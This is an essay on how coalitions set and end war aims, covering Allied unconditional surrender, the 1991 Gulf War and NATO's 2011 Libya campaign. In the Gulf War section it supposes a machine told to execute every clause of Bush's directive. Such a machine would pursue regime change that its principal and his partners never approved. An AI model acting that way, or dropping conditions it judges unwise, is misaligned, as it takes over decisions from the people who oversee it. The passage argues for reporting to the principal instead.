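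The increase in Soviet demands fits the bargaining account of war, because Soviet prospects had improved greatly since the winter. Martin concedes that Hitler's refusals make it hard to tell a serious offer from a lure, but he has little doubt that Stalin was ready in 1943 to settle on terms that the West was then denying him. Stalin may have been ready to settle earlier. Euromaidan Press' *Archives show Stalin was ready to give Hitler Ukraine and the Baltics* reports the historian Nikita Petrov's conclusion that Stalin probed for a deal within days of the invasion. But his armies were collapsing in 1941, so his choices then are a poor guide to what he would have accepted two years later.

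Much depends on Kleist's go-between, Edgar Clauss, a businessman in Stockholm who claimed direct connections with the Soviet embassy. An interrogation report on Kleist, released by the CIA (1946), describes Clauss as something of an adventurer who hoped to make a fortune from trade between Russia and Germany. Kleist thought poorly of Clauss at first, until a friend assured him that German military attachés could vouch for the man. The interrogators thought Kleist's information appeared reliable but noted his bad memory for dates. As a former official of Hitler's government, Kleist also had good reason to present himself as a peacemaker.

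Some of the rumors were German propaganda. *GERMAN HOPES*, a London dispatch of August 1943 in Papers Past, reported that German diplomats were spreading rumors of a separate Russian peace to frighten neutral countries and hold on to Germany's smaller allies. Stalin could also benefit from such talk. Martin himself argues that the contacts helped Stalin press the West for a second front and for recognition of his frontiers.

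Historians disagree about whether the meetings took place and whether the offers were genuine. Martin regards the offers as Stalin's, while skeptics suspect that Clauss invented or inflated them, or that Moscow wanted the West to hear about them. The evidence for contacts is good, but the evidence that Stalin authorized the terms is much weaker because it comes mainly from the German side.

Hitler never tested whether Stalin would make a separate peace. When Mussolini urged him to make peace with Russia in April 1943, Hitler replied that the war there was his life's work. Japan kept offering to mediate until September 1944. The Axis partners thus also disagreed about which war to end, and in Martin's view Hitler's refusal helped push Italy toward a separate peace with the West.

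Stalin had some grounds for suspicion too. The CIA's *Himmler Pitches Washington* describes an offer that emissaries of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, made to an American agent in Stockholm. Himmler's side would remove Hitler and make peace with the West, leaving Germany to fight only the Soviet Union.

### How a maximal demand holds a coalition together

Unconditional surrender was the largest demand the coalition could make, so no partner had to reveal how much less it would accept, and the partners did not have to agree on which German concessions mattered most. They could not have agreed in April 1943, when Germany announced that it had found mass graves of Polish officers and the Polish government in London asked the Red Cross to investigate. Stalin blamed the Germans for the killings and broke off relations with the Poles, who had also signed the Declaration by United Nations.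 Soviet police had murdered the officers, as Moscow admitted in 1990. Churchill warned Stalin that German propaganda was using the story to divide the allies. An agreed list of peace terms would have had to include Poland's frontiers, and demanding unconditional surrender allowed the three powers to put off that quarrel and keep fighting.

The demand for unconditional surrender also made a separate peace easier to recognize. If the partners had published terms, a government caught talking to Germany could have claimed to be exploring them. Because there were no terms to discuss, any talks were suspicious. In 1918 Germany had been able to accept Wilson's published program before his partners agreed to it, but in 1943 no partner had such a program.

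A separate peace could still be tempting. In the example above, a Soviet Union with a reservation point of 35 would gain from a German offer of 50. If it would lose another 20 from an open breach, for instance in American supplies, it would need more than 55 and would turn the offer down. This deterrent works only while a partner needs something from the others. Wider statistics are needed to judge whether written pledges against separate peace usually restrain governments.

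### Did it prolong the war?

The demand for unconditional surrender bound the Allies together, but it also gave Germany little reason to stop fighting. Von Hassell and Macrae call it an enormous impediment to peace. They say Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, was jubilant because he could hardly have invented a better way to persuade Germans to fight to the end. Marshall and Eisenhower came to doubt the policy, and Eisenhower hoped to soften it before the Normandy landing, but Roosevelt refused to change it. A December 1943 newspaper comment, preserved by Papers Past, argued that only the government, the army and the Gestapo could make peace for Germany, and that surrender would end all three.

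The objection is weak when applied to Hitler. He had turned down or ignored approaches from the Soviet side when Germany still held much of Europe. Martin finds only one official German peace initiative in the whole war, in February 1945. Hitler approved it half-heartedly, and it required the Allies to leave the Nazis in power. Milder terms could have shortened the war only if they had persuaded other Germans to remove Hitler.

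Martin thinks the demand for unconditional surrender gave Hitler's German opponents an argument for acting. He blames the failure of their efforts on the Allies' refusal, mainly an American one, to relax the demand even for a new government. Defenders of the demand can point to Italy, which changed its leader and surrendered within eight months of Casablanca. But the Allied commanders dealing with Italy had permission to hint at better treatment, and they had just conquered Sicily.

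Any such hint to Germany would have been harder to give without alarming Stalin, because the Germans most interested in it wanted to keep fighting him. Late in 1943 Himmler told the British through a Swedish businessman that he was ready to send two men to learn what unconditional surrender meant. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British told Molotov about the approach and asked for Soviet approval of their reply.

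## The coalition against Iraq in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and several dozen states joined the United States to drive it out. They wanted different things for Iraq itself, but they could all agree that its army should leave Kuwait. By demanding little beyond that, they put off their quarrels over the rest. The Allies had also put off their quarrels over peace terms in 1943, but they did so by demanding Germany's unconditional surrender.

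A small demand can divide a coalition in a way that a demand for unconditional surrender doesn't, because the enemy can meet it and stay in power. Iraq could offer to leave Kuwait while keeping its army, its weapons programs and its president, Saddam Hussein. A partner that cared only about Kuwait would then have no reason to go on fighting, while a partner that feared Saddam would lose its best chance to weaken him. Iraq made a similar offer in February 1991.

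### What the partners wanted for Iraq

President George H. W. Bush wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and too weak to invade again. In *A Hope, Not a Policy*, a history of American policy in the crisis, Stieb separates freeing Kuwait from the "Saddam problem", two earlier historians' term for how to deal with Saddam Hussein in the long run. American officials planned to keep economic sanctions in place until Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, and they hoped that Iraqi generals would overthrow Saddam. They knew that their partners had agreed only to free Kuwait, and expected many of them to see disarming Iraq as "moving the goalposts".

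Saudi Arabia wanted the Iraqi army off its border but was nervous about what might follow Saddam. According to Stieb, the Saudis and Kuwaitis preferred a weakened Iraq under its Sunni minority, even if Saddam stayed in charge, to an Iraq run by its Shia majority, who might side with Iran. Some partners outside the Gulf also feared that Iraq would fall apart. The Cato Institute quotes Italy's foreign minister on the danger of a "Lebanonization of Iraq". Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official during the war, recalled twenty years later at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf War* panel that the Turks had feared a protected Kurdish zone in northern Iraq would destabilize the region.

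Other leaders' views appear in Soviet notes of telephone calls, published with the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Tariq Aziz* (1991). John Major of Britain, François Mitterrand of France and Hosni Mubarak of Egypt said they did not trust Saddam. Mubarak had once asked Washington to let the Arab states handle Saddam, but now complained that Saddam had lied to him too many times. Hafez Assad of Syria also spoke of problems with the Iraqi leadership, but he was much more favorable to a negotiated end to the war.

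Syria and Turkey could help the coalition without invading Iraq. In his written orders for the war, the White House's *National Security Directive 54* (1991), Bush told his officials to encourage both countries to move more troops to their borders with Iraq, so that Saddam would have to take forces away from Kuwait.

Israel was also Iraq's enemy, but Washington wanted it to stay out of the war. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater Confirming Iraqi Missile Attacks on Israel* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced on 17 January that Iraq had fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American planners had worried about this for months. In The National Interest's *Inchon in the Desert*, a former Pentagon official recalls their fear that Israel would retaliate and that some Arab partners would then abandon the coalition. The attacks on Israel therefore worked like a wedge strategy, although Israel was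 outside the coalition. Bush had ordered his officials to discourage Israel from fighting, and the United States would use force against Iraq if Iraq attacked Israel. Coalition aircraft targeted the missile sites, and Israel did not retaliate.

### Resolution 678

The partners took their common aim from the United Nations. Bush later explained, in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Persian Gulf Answers for Ken Walsh*, that a UN resolution would help bring together the states willing to send forces and would commit major powers such as China. In *Resolution 678* (1990), the UN Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply with the Council's earlier resolutions. Twelve members voted in favor, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

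After the deadline, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to enforce Resolution 660, which demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally, and the resolutions that followed it. They could also use those means to "restore international peace and security in the area". Anyone could check whether Iraqi troops had left Kuwait, but the partners had no agreed test for peace and security. One government could consider the area secure once Kuwait was free, and another only once Iraq had disarmed. Stieb writes that Bush's administration relied on the phrase about peace and security for its aim of a stable Gulf, although officials thought they would need a further resolution to keep sanctions on Iraq until it disarmed.

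Resolution 678 had no end date and no procedure for deciding when its purposes had been met. The states using force had only to keep the Security Council informed. A government that regretted its vote could not easily withdraw its consent, because ending the authorization would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The Soviet Union voted for the resolution, and three months later it tried to stop the ground war.

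### A termination condition in writing

Bush signed National Security Directive 54 on 15 January, the day before the bombing began. It authorized military action for four purposes:

- to make all Iraqi forces leave Kuwait, immediately and unconditionally
- to restore Kuwait's legitimate government
- to protect the lives of American citizens abroad
- to promote the security and stability of the Persian Gulf

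The directive also listed military missions, such as destroying Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and eliminating the Republican Guard, Saddam's most loyal troops, as an effective fighting force. Under its last paragraph, military operations would end only when Bush determined that the four purposes had been met. He wanted the partners to participate in operations as much as possible, but gave them no role in that decision.

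The rule for ending the war left President Bush a great deal of freedom. He could hardly declare Kuwait free with Iraqi troops still in it, but he could decide for himself when the Gulf was secure and stable. The rule did not require the army to complete its missions, so he could also end the war before it had. He did so, and surviving Republican Guard units went south in March to put down a rebellion.

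Another paragraph of the directive seemed to leave Bush less freedom. If Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorist acts against the United States or its partners, or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, replacing Iraq's leaders would become "an explicit objective" of the United States. On 22 February Bush told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that Iraq was destroying the oil fields. According to the White House record of the call, *Telcon with President Mikhail Gorbachev of the USSR on February 22 1991* (1991), he described aerial photographs of the blackest fire imaginable over almost all of Kuwait. He used the fires as a reason to give Saddam no more time, but he did not say they had changed his war aims. As the National Security Archive notes in its commentary on the directive, the United States decided not to try to replace Saddam's regime.

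We can only infer why Bush did not act on the clause. The most likely reason is that the fires changed none of his objections to overthrowing Saddam. His officials thought that overthrowing him would mean occupying Iraq, perhaps while fighting guerrillas, and that the country might break up. They also expected the Iraqi army to remove Saddam for them. Bush wrote in his diary on 31 January that the more Iraqis suffered, the more likely someone was to "take the guy out of there". Stieb reports that Bush was still saying on 20 February that eliminating Saddam was not the goal, though in many ways it was the only answer.

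The clause may also have been more useful as a threat than as a plan, since a government can benefit from threatening to remove a ruler if he burns oil fields without wanting to do so once they are burning. But the directive was top secret, so it could deter Saddam only if Washington warned him some other way.

Suppose that Bush had given the directive to a machine and told it to carry out every clause. On 22 February it would have compared the photographs with the text and started planning to remove Saddam, two days before the ground war. The man who wrote the clause did not want this, and his partners had never agreed to it. The machine would also have had to settle several questions that the clause leaves open:

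- **How much damage counts.** The clause does not say how many wells Iraq had to burn before it had "destroyed" the fields.
- **Who judges the evidence.** Iraq denied the American accusations and offered to admit an international commission.
- **When the war may end.** The stop rule mentions only the four original purposes. A literal reader could conclude that the war may end with Saddam still in office, or that a new objective must be met like the others.

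A safer clause would have the machine tell Bush that Iraq appeared to have met the condition, show him its evidence and ask whether he wanted to adopt the new aim. The machine would keep to the existing aims until he answered. If the coalition shared the planner, it would have to ask the partners as well, since their soldiers would also be fighting for the new aim. But an enemy who knows that the threat is open to review will take it less seriously.

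The 1991 case does not justify letting a machine ignore conditions that look unwise. The oil-field clause and the stop rule were in the same document, and a planner that dropped the clause might also drop the stop rule.

### The Soviet plan

The Soviet Union and Iran began looking for a settlement in early February. Soviet and American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Iran's role was almost equal to the Soviet Union's, and that both governments were worried about American intentions in the Gulf. On 15 February Iraq said for the first time that it would comply with the UN demand to withdraw, but it set conditions. According to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Friday, February 15, 1991*, these included Israel's withdrawal from the occupied territories, reparations for Iraq and the removal of Kuwait's ruling family. Bush called the offer "a cruel hoax".

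Gorbachev presented his own plan to Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, on 18 February. When Aziz returned to Moscow with an answer, Gorbachev told him that the Americans were now counting hours rather than days. Iraq had wanted three or four months to withdraw, then six weeks, and Gorbachev got the period down to 21 days. On 22 February the coalition published its own terms.

| | Soviet plan | Coalition terms |
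|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal begins | the day after a ceasefire | by noon in New York on 23 February |
| Iraq leaves Kuwait City | within 4 days | within 48 hours |
| Iraq leaves all of Kuwait | within 21 days | within 7 days |
| The other UN resolutions | lapse once Iraq has left | remain in force |
| Who watches the withdrawal | observers or peacekeepers chosen by the Security Council | no outside monitors, but coalition aircraft control Kuwait's airspace |

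Much of the argument was about the timetable. Gorbachev said no army could get out in seven days, and Aziz said there were 500,000 soldiers in Kuwait. Bush replied that his military was certain it could be done, and that he had first proposed only four days. A shorter deadline would probably have made the Iraqis leave more of their heavy weapons behind.

The lapse of the other resolutions was a larger difference, because it would have ended the sanctions that Washington was counting on to disarm Iraq after the war. Under the Soviet plan, Saddam would have given up Kuwait, kept his army and escaped the main pressure on him. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Turnabout Could Bedevil Bush's Strategy* (1991) reported officials' concern that drawn-out talks could derail Bush's plans to reduce Saddam's power. The least Washington would accept was more than its announced aim of a free Kuwait, whereas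 governments often announce more than they would settle for.

Bush told Gorbachev on 22 February that his position was "a unanimous coalition view". The next morning Iraq accepted the Soviet plan, and Gorbachev telephoned the partners to ask for a meeting of the Security Council that could combine the two sets of terms. Their answers are a good test of Bush's claim:

- **Britain.** Major said that it was too late to discuss anything except the UN resolutions and the terms Bush had presented for the coalition.
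- **Italy.** Giulio Andreotti, the prime minister, thought that the two positions were very close and promised to try to influence Bush. Many people feared that Saddam would keep his army, he said, but they could discuss that later.
- **Egypt.** Mubarak believed that Saddam was playing for time and that a Council meeting would give it to him.
- **France.** Mitterrand insisted on seven days. He would not join a new initiative, because France had obligations to its partners and could not act in isolation.
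- **Syria.** Assad praised Gorbachev's efforts to prevent a military solution and wished him success.

The coalition was not unanimous in private. Assad may only have been polite to an old friend in a ten-minute call, but Andreotti clearly wanted a compromise. Still, nobody broke with the coalition in public, and Mitterrand gave the clearest reason. He thought the joint statement already issued by the United States, Britain, France and other countries had settled the question. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Francois Mitterrand* (1991) records that two days earlier he had agreed with Gorbachev that it was important to get a plain answer from Iraq. Once the coalition had published precise terms, a partner could no longer explore a different deal without openly breaking with its allies.

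Gorbachev had little left to bargain with. When he proposed going back to the Security Council, Bush answered that Resolution 678 already gave him a mandate. Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev (1991) had written in his diary that the Soviet Union had in effect agreed to military action by backing that resolution. The deadline passed, and the ground war began on 24 February. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2011) describes captured Iraqi records in which Saddam told his aides that day that Gorbachev had tricked them. Saddam had evidently expected Moscow to delay the attack, but his anger does not show whether he would have carried out the withdrawal.

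Bush, his advisers and the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, agreed on 27 February to impose terms without waiting for Saddam to request a ceasefire, according to HuffPost's *Desert Storm Turns Twenty*. The fighting stopped at 8 a.m. on 28 February. Richard Haass, who had handled the Middle East on Bush's staff, later thought that another day or two of fighting would have destroyed only slightly more of Iraq's forces.

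### Did the partners keep Washington out of Baghdad?

When the war ended, American troops were about 150 miles from Baghdad and Saddam was still in power. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, defended the decision to stop there in their 1998 memoir, *A World Transformed*. If the troops had gone on, they wrote, the United States would have had to occupy Baghdad and rule Iraq, and "the coalition would instantly have collapsed". Snopes quotes the passage, which predicts that the Arab partners would have deserted in anger and other allies would have followed. Bush also argued that going in would have meant "unilaterally exceeding the United Nations mandate", in lines reproduced in *George H.W. Bush on Why Invading Iraq was a Bad Idea* (Cole, 2004).

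Bush and Scowcroft were probably right that occupying Iraq would have made the coalition collapse. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist who has studied why partners abandon coalition wars, also judges that it would probably have fractured. The worry predated the war. In December 1990, Haass was already warning that the partners might balk at disarming Iraq, a much smaller step than occupying it.

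Washington did not want to go to Baghdad, so its partners' objections were not what kept it from going. Stieb finds that the administration unanimously rejected overthrowing Saddam as a war aim, and that senior officials recall no significant dissent. Besides the dangers of an occupation, they had two reasons unrelated to keeping the coalition together: they wanted Iraq to remain strong enough to balance Iran, and they doubted that Saddam's successor would be any better. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel, Scowcroft stressed the balance with Iran. Wolfowitz, who thought the war had ended badly, said he knew of nobody in the group who had argued for occupying Baghdad.

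The argument that the UN mandate ruled out removing Saddam is weaker than it sounds. Washington had read "peace and security in the area" broadly enough to cover its plans for weakening Iraq. It is debatable whether the phrase could also have covered his removal, but Bush never tried to read it that broadly.

The partners had more influence on the war before it started. Bush needed a coalition, and a promise to free Kuwait could attract governments that would never have joined a war to overthrow Saddam. The partners also affected when the war began. In his directive of January 1991, Bush gave several reasons for not waiting longer for sanctions to work, including that delay would threaten the coalition's political cohesion. He tried to keep Israel out of the war for the same reason.

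The rebellions of March 1991 are a better test of whether partners held Washington back, because some American officials wanted to do more. Shia rebels in the south and Kurds in the north rose against Saddam, and his army used helicopters to crush the southern revolt while American pilots flew overhead. Wolfowitz thought the United States should have stopped the helicopters. Haass feared that stopping them would draw the United States into a longer war, and he also worried about whether the coalition would hold together.

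Wolfowitz said that when he went to Saudi Arabia with Secretary of State James Baker after the war, two princes, one of them the foreign minister, urged the Americans to support the rebels and said they were not afraid of Iraq's Shia. "It was our own decision," he said of Washington's choice to stop. Wolfowitz favored helping the rebels, so this account supports his own position, and it is hard to reconcile with Stieb's evidence that the Saudis encouraged American restraint because they feared a Shia government. The princes may have changed their minds after seeing that Saddam had survived. They may also have been willing to let Iraqis overthrow him while still opposing an American occupation.

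## NATO's campaign in Libya in 2011

In 2011 a coalition went to war in Libya to protect civilians, but its members never settled how they would know that civilians were safe. Some supported stopping once the Libyan army pulled back from the towns it was attacking, while others wanted to fight on until Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had gone. Both sides could cite the UN resolution that authorized the campaign. The coalition of 1991 had a single aim that anyone could check, the withdrawal of Iraqi troops from Kuwait.

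Gaddafi had ruled since 1969. A revolt against him began in February 2011, and by mid-March his forces were close to Benghazi, the rebels' main city.

### Resolution 1973

On 17 March the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack. It also banned flights over Libya, tightened the arms embargo and ruled out a foreign occupation force. It did not mention removing Gaddafi. Like Resolution 678 of 1990, which authorized force against Iraq, it had no end date.

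The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011) summarizes each government's statement on the resolution. Russia complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the limits of the engagement would be. China had asked specific questions and received no answers, but let the text pass because the Arab League and the African Union wanted action. India thought the Council had too little information. Brazil doubted that force would protect civilians and feared it would do them more harm than good.

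A government's vote on the resolution was a poor guide to the ending it preferred. Germany did not vote for it, although its ambassador said that Gaddafi and his associates "must relinquish power immediately", which was close to what France and Britain wanted. He warned of a long war that could spread across the region, and said Germany would send no forces. South Africa voted for the resolution while backing an African Union mission to negotiate a settlement.

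French, British and American forces began attacking on 19 March, and NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month.

### Three conditions and a newspaper article

NATO's foreign ministers met in Berlin on 14 April. According to Trend, all 28 members and six other countries taking part in the campaign agreed on the terms for ending it. In a statement published by NATO (2011), they promised to keep up the pressure until Libya had met three conditions.

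| Condition | What an outside observer could check | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks and threats of attack against civilians have ended | Whether shelling and air raids have stopped | How long the quiet must last, and what counts as a threat |
| The regime has "verifiably withdrawn to bases" all its forces, including snipers and mercenaries | Whether tanks and artillery have left the twelve places listed | Who verifies it, and how anyone would find the snipers |
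| The regime permits immediate, full, safe and unhindered humanitarian access | Whether aid convoys get through | Whether one blocked road is a breach |

The condition on aid was the easiest to judge, since relief agencies could report whether they were reaching people. An observer could have confirmed most of the withdrawal from the air, but could not have certified that every threat had ended. An army that has returned to its barracks can be ordered out again, so the threat lasts as long as someone willing to give that order is in charge. In the UK government's account of the meeting, NATO was determined to continue as long as Libyan civilians were under threat. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, NATO's secretary general, said he could not imagine that threat disappearing with Gaddafi in power.

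The ministers endorsed a call for Gaddafi's departure that the Contact Group, a wider set of governments dealing with Libya, had made in Doha the day before. However, they put this in a separate paragraph and did not make it a condition for ending the military mission. The statement assigned "wider political guidance" to the Contact Group, while the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, directed the mission. A government could therefore want Gaddafi to go without agreeing to bomb Libya until he left.

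In an article published the next day, *Libya's Pathway to Peace*, US President Obama, British Prime Minister Cameron and French President Sarkozy blurred that distinction. They wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but also that "so long as Qaddafi is in power, NATO must maintain its operations" and that he had to "go and go for good". Shackle (2011), in *Obama, Sarkozy and Cameron*, called the article the leaders' first explicit statement that they were seeking regime change. *Leaders describe path to peace in Libya*, a US military press report by Garamone, noted both that the mission had not changed and that operations would continue until Gaddafi left power.

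AG Friedensforschung, citing Spiegel, reports that Sarkozy and Cameron drafted the article in Paris on 13 April, before the ministers met in Berlin, and that Obama asked to sign after seeing a copy. In it, the leaders of three of NATO's 28 members announced what NATO must do. Lindley-French (2011), at the Atlantic Council, mocked the ministers' statement in *Welcome to NATO Operation Protecting Disunity* and thought the leaders' article more sober.

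If Gaddafi had stopped the shelling in May, sent his troops back to their bases and opened the roads to aid, some signatories of the Berlin statement could have called that success, but under the article the bombing would have continued. The article was public, so he had little reason to end his siege of Misrata, a rebel-held city in the west, if doing so would not stop the air strikes. The Berlin conditions also placed no obligations on the rebels, who could have moved into any town his army left.

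### How 28 governments kept one campaign going

A NATO proposal passes without a vote if no member objects. The secretary general often circulates a draft with a deadline, after which silence counts as consent. Every government therefore has a veto, but using it means publicly blocking something its allies want to do.

Reluctant members had the easier option of letting the mission go ahead without taking part. Governments that consented in the North Atlantic Council did not have to send anything, and those that sent forces could restrict their use through national caveats. Germany let NATO take over the campaign but withdrew its ships in the Mediterranean from NATO command and its crews from NATO's surveillance aircraft. Dutch fighters patrolled the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets. Italy lent its air bases from the start but did not agree to carry out strikes until late April.

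A minority of NATO members did most of the fighting. In June the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, complained that every member had voted for the mission, but fewer than half had taken part and fewer than a third had been willing to carry out air strikes. By the usual count, eight members bombed Libya: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States.

This arrangement made consensus easier to reach and keep. A partner that contributes little to a war has little reason to demand its end, so letting governments stay out removed much of their motive for using the veto. But it also left the campaign short of aircraft. In Berlin, Rasmussen asked for more fighter jets, and Bryant (2011) reported in *NATO Asks Other Members to Do More in Libya* that the ministers left still divided over how to intensify the air campaign.

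The campaign strained small air forces. Norway had sent six fighters and flown about a tenth of the strikes, but it announced in June that it could not keep this up and withdrew them by 1 August. Its withdrawal did not affect when the war ended. The rest of the coalition carried on, and the rebels entered Tripoli, the capital, three weeks later.

On 22 June, Italy's foreign minister, Franco Frattini, called for all sides to suspend the fighting immediately so that aid could get in. A few days earlier, a NATO air strike had killed civilians in Tripoli by mistake. France and NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, rejected the idea, and the bombing continued.

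Italy had more power over the mission a few weeks earlier, when NATO decided to extend it for 90 days from 27 June. That decision needed the consent of every member, so NATO's mandate to its commanders would have run out if Italy had refused. Once Italy had agreed, it could stop the mission early only with the consent of every other member. Under a fixed term, a government that wants to stop can block renewal, but until the term expires, a government that wants to continue can block an early end.

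Refusing to renew NATO's mission might have ended it without ending the war. France had been content at first to fight without NATO, and could have tried to do so again with Britain. Italy also had influence through its bases, because flying from farther away would have been slower and more expensive. It did not threaten to refuse renewal or to withdraw the bases.

### Arms and advisers outside NATO's command

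Several partners also helped the rebels directly. Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to Benghazi in April. At the end of June the French military confirmed that it had dropped weapons to rebels in the mountains southwest of Tripoli. Qatar also supplied weapons and advisers. None of this was under NATO's command, and NATO's ships were meanwhile enforcing an arms embargo on Libya.

In Resolution 1973, the UN Security Council asked states to inspect ships and aircraft that might be carrying weapons to Libya. But it also authorized measures to protect civilians "notwithstanding paragraph 9" of an earlier resolution, which contained the arms embargo. Some governments argued that this allowed them to arm people who were defending civilians, while others thought the embargo covered both sides.

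Qatari and Emirati help may have decided the war. David Richards, the head of the British armed forces in 2011, told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the Qataris and Emiratis had played a major role in the ground operation (*Oral evidence*, 2016). He was not certain that, without them and the Libyan militias, air power would have brought Gaddafi down as it did. The North Atlantic Council could set conditions for stopping its own aircraft, but it had no authority over the people advancing on Tripoli.

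### Chances to negotiate

Richards had wanted the governments to stop and reconsider much earlier. The British military plan was to evacuate civilians from Libya, prevent the fall of Benghazi, and then pause, perhaps with a ceasefire, so that politicians could try to negotiate with Gaddafi. If talks failed and civilians were still in danger, the campaign might have to resume.

He told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Britain's allies did not accept the pause, and that events were moving too fast for the idea to gain much support in London. He also thought the allies could have insisted on some kind of ceasefire, because the rebels depended on them. Nobody tested this, and the rebels, who were gaining ground, saw no need to stop.

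The African Union had its own plan, which called for an immediate ceasefire, humanitarian aid and talks on a political transition. Resolution 1973 had noted the African Union's decision to send a committee of leaders to Libya. On 10 April the South African president, Jacob Zuma, announced in Tripoli that Gaddafi had accepted the plan. The rebel leaders in Benghazi rejected it the next day because it did not require Gaddafi to leave.

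Gaddafi gave up little by accepting, since his forces kept attacking Misrata while the committee was in the country. A ceasefire with monitors would still have revealed more about his intentions than an announcement could. But the rebels had good reason to refuse one, because they had been losing to Gaddafi's army before the air strikes began and could now hope to win. In the bargaining account's terms, the intervention had raised their reservation point above any deal that left him in office. Four days after they refused, the leaders of America, Britain and France took the same position in print.

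### The parliamentary report

The British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee examined how a mission to protect civilians had ended with the fall of a government. Its *3rd Report* (2016) concluded that by the summer of 2011 the limited intervention "had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change". It noted that the coalition had secured Benghazi in less than 24 hours.

The committee also criticized the original decision. It said the government had taken some of Gaddafi's threats at face value and overlooked the Islamist extremists among the rebels. The Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign* quotes the committee's finding that the strategy rested on "erroneous assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence". Richards supported part of this criticism, recalling that when he asked for more explanation of Libya's tribes, an expert told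 him they were not a factor.

The British government denied that its aim had drifted. In a reply quoted by Middle East Eye, it said its objective "remained clear at all times: to protect civilians and to promote stability", and that attacking military sites was appropriate once the regime had failed to observe a ceasefire. According to Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), the government said its thinking had moved on to regime change only when Gaddafi's regime "lost all legitimacy" in June 2011.

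That date is hard to believe. In April, Cameron had signed the article demanding Gaddafi's departure, and the Berlin statement had used the same words about legitimacy. Britain's ambassador had told the Security Council on 17 March that the regime had lost its legitimacy. Richards remembered everyone being focused on regime change by April.

Critics on the other side thought the committee had been too easy on the government. Peace News, a British antiwar paper, argued that the committee's own evidence showed a government set on overthrowing Gaddafi from the beginning. Richards's testimony does not fully fit either version. He had no doubt that the first aim was to save Benghazi, but he said that during the fighting there, an increasingly influential group was already arguing that protecting civilians meant getting rid of Gaddafi. He was speaking five years later and had an interest in appearing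 cautious. Still, his account best explains how the aim could change without any meeting that decided on it, because people who wanted different endings could all support the next air strike.

### Could civilians have been safe under Gaddafi?

Those who wanted Gaddafi gone had a serious argument that his removal was the only reliable way to carry out the mandate. Obama and colleagues wrote that the towns that had resisted him would face "a fearful vengeance" if he stayed. This was a commitment problem, because Gaddafi could promise to spare Misrata, but nothing would hold him to it once the aircraft had left. In its 2016 reply, the British government made a similar point, describing him as unpredictable and able to carry out his threats.

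The argument is a better reason to distrust a bare promise than to refuse every settlement, because a coalition can sometimes make promises easier to enforce. NATO could have kept aircraft in Italy, for example, and threatened to resume the bombing if Libyan tanks left their bases. Such a guarantee would have been expensive and might have lasted for years, as the no-fly zones over Iraq did after 1991. The ban on an occupation force also limited what anyone could do on the ground.

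The argument also assumes that civilians would be safer after Gaddafi fell. The three leaders warned that leaving him in power would make Libya a failed state and might create a haven for extremists. The committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, listed the collapse of the state and the spread of Islamist extremism among the results of removing him. Keeping Gaddafi might not have been better, since the civil war might have continued and caused the same collapse. But a condition for ending the war that depended on civilians' safety needed a forecast of what would replace him, and Richards said the majority had rather ignored his questions about that.

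### Agreement through vague wording

Resolution 1973 passed because governments that disagreed about how the war should end could each interpret it in their own way. Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed a text authorizing the overthrow of Gaddafi, while France and Britain would have been much less attracted to one that required the coalition to stop after saving Benghazi. The Council also had little time to agree on more exact wording, as the French foreign minister told it that it might have only hours to act.

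A skeptical government might let such a resolution pass if it thinks a larger war is unlikely enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values a short operation to save Benghazi at 10, a war to overthrow Gaddafi at −30, and no action at 0. If it puts the chance of the larger war at *q*, the resolution's expected value is 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, or 10 − 40*q*. This is positive when *q* is below one in four, so the government should then let the resolution pass. A government that would welcome either outcome can vote for it whatever *q* is.

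Once the operation had begun, the governments flying the aircraft chose how to read the authorization. The skeptics had little control over this because France, Britain or the United States could have vetoed any attempt to withdraw it, as with Resolution 678. Russia and China came to expect that a future authorization would also lead to the larger war. On 4 October 2011, while the Libyan campaign was still going on, they vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Russia may have wanted a veto anyway, since Syria was its ally. But *Libya intervention destroyed great power unity in rush to regime change*, an opinion article in Middle East Eye, makes the same connection, arguing that Gaddafi's overthrow had poisoned trust and made later cooperation much harder.

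Vague wording had a different effect inside NATO, where it spared governments from voting against their allies. Members who disliked the leaders' article could point to the Berlin conditions, and nobody had to declare whether Libya had met them. This was possible only while Gaddafi's forces were plainly still attacking people. An offer that met two of the conditions and left the third in dispute would have forced members to say what they had agreed to.

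### How the mission closed

Tripoli fell to the rebels in late August, and Gaddafi went into hiding. He no longer effectively ruled the country, but his supporters were still fighting, and in September NATO extended the mission by another 90 days. The last large battle was for Sirte, his home city, which the rebels besieged and shelled while it was full of civilians. The Berlin condition on attacks covered attacks by either side, but NATO kept striking Gaddafi's forces.

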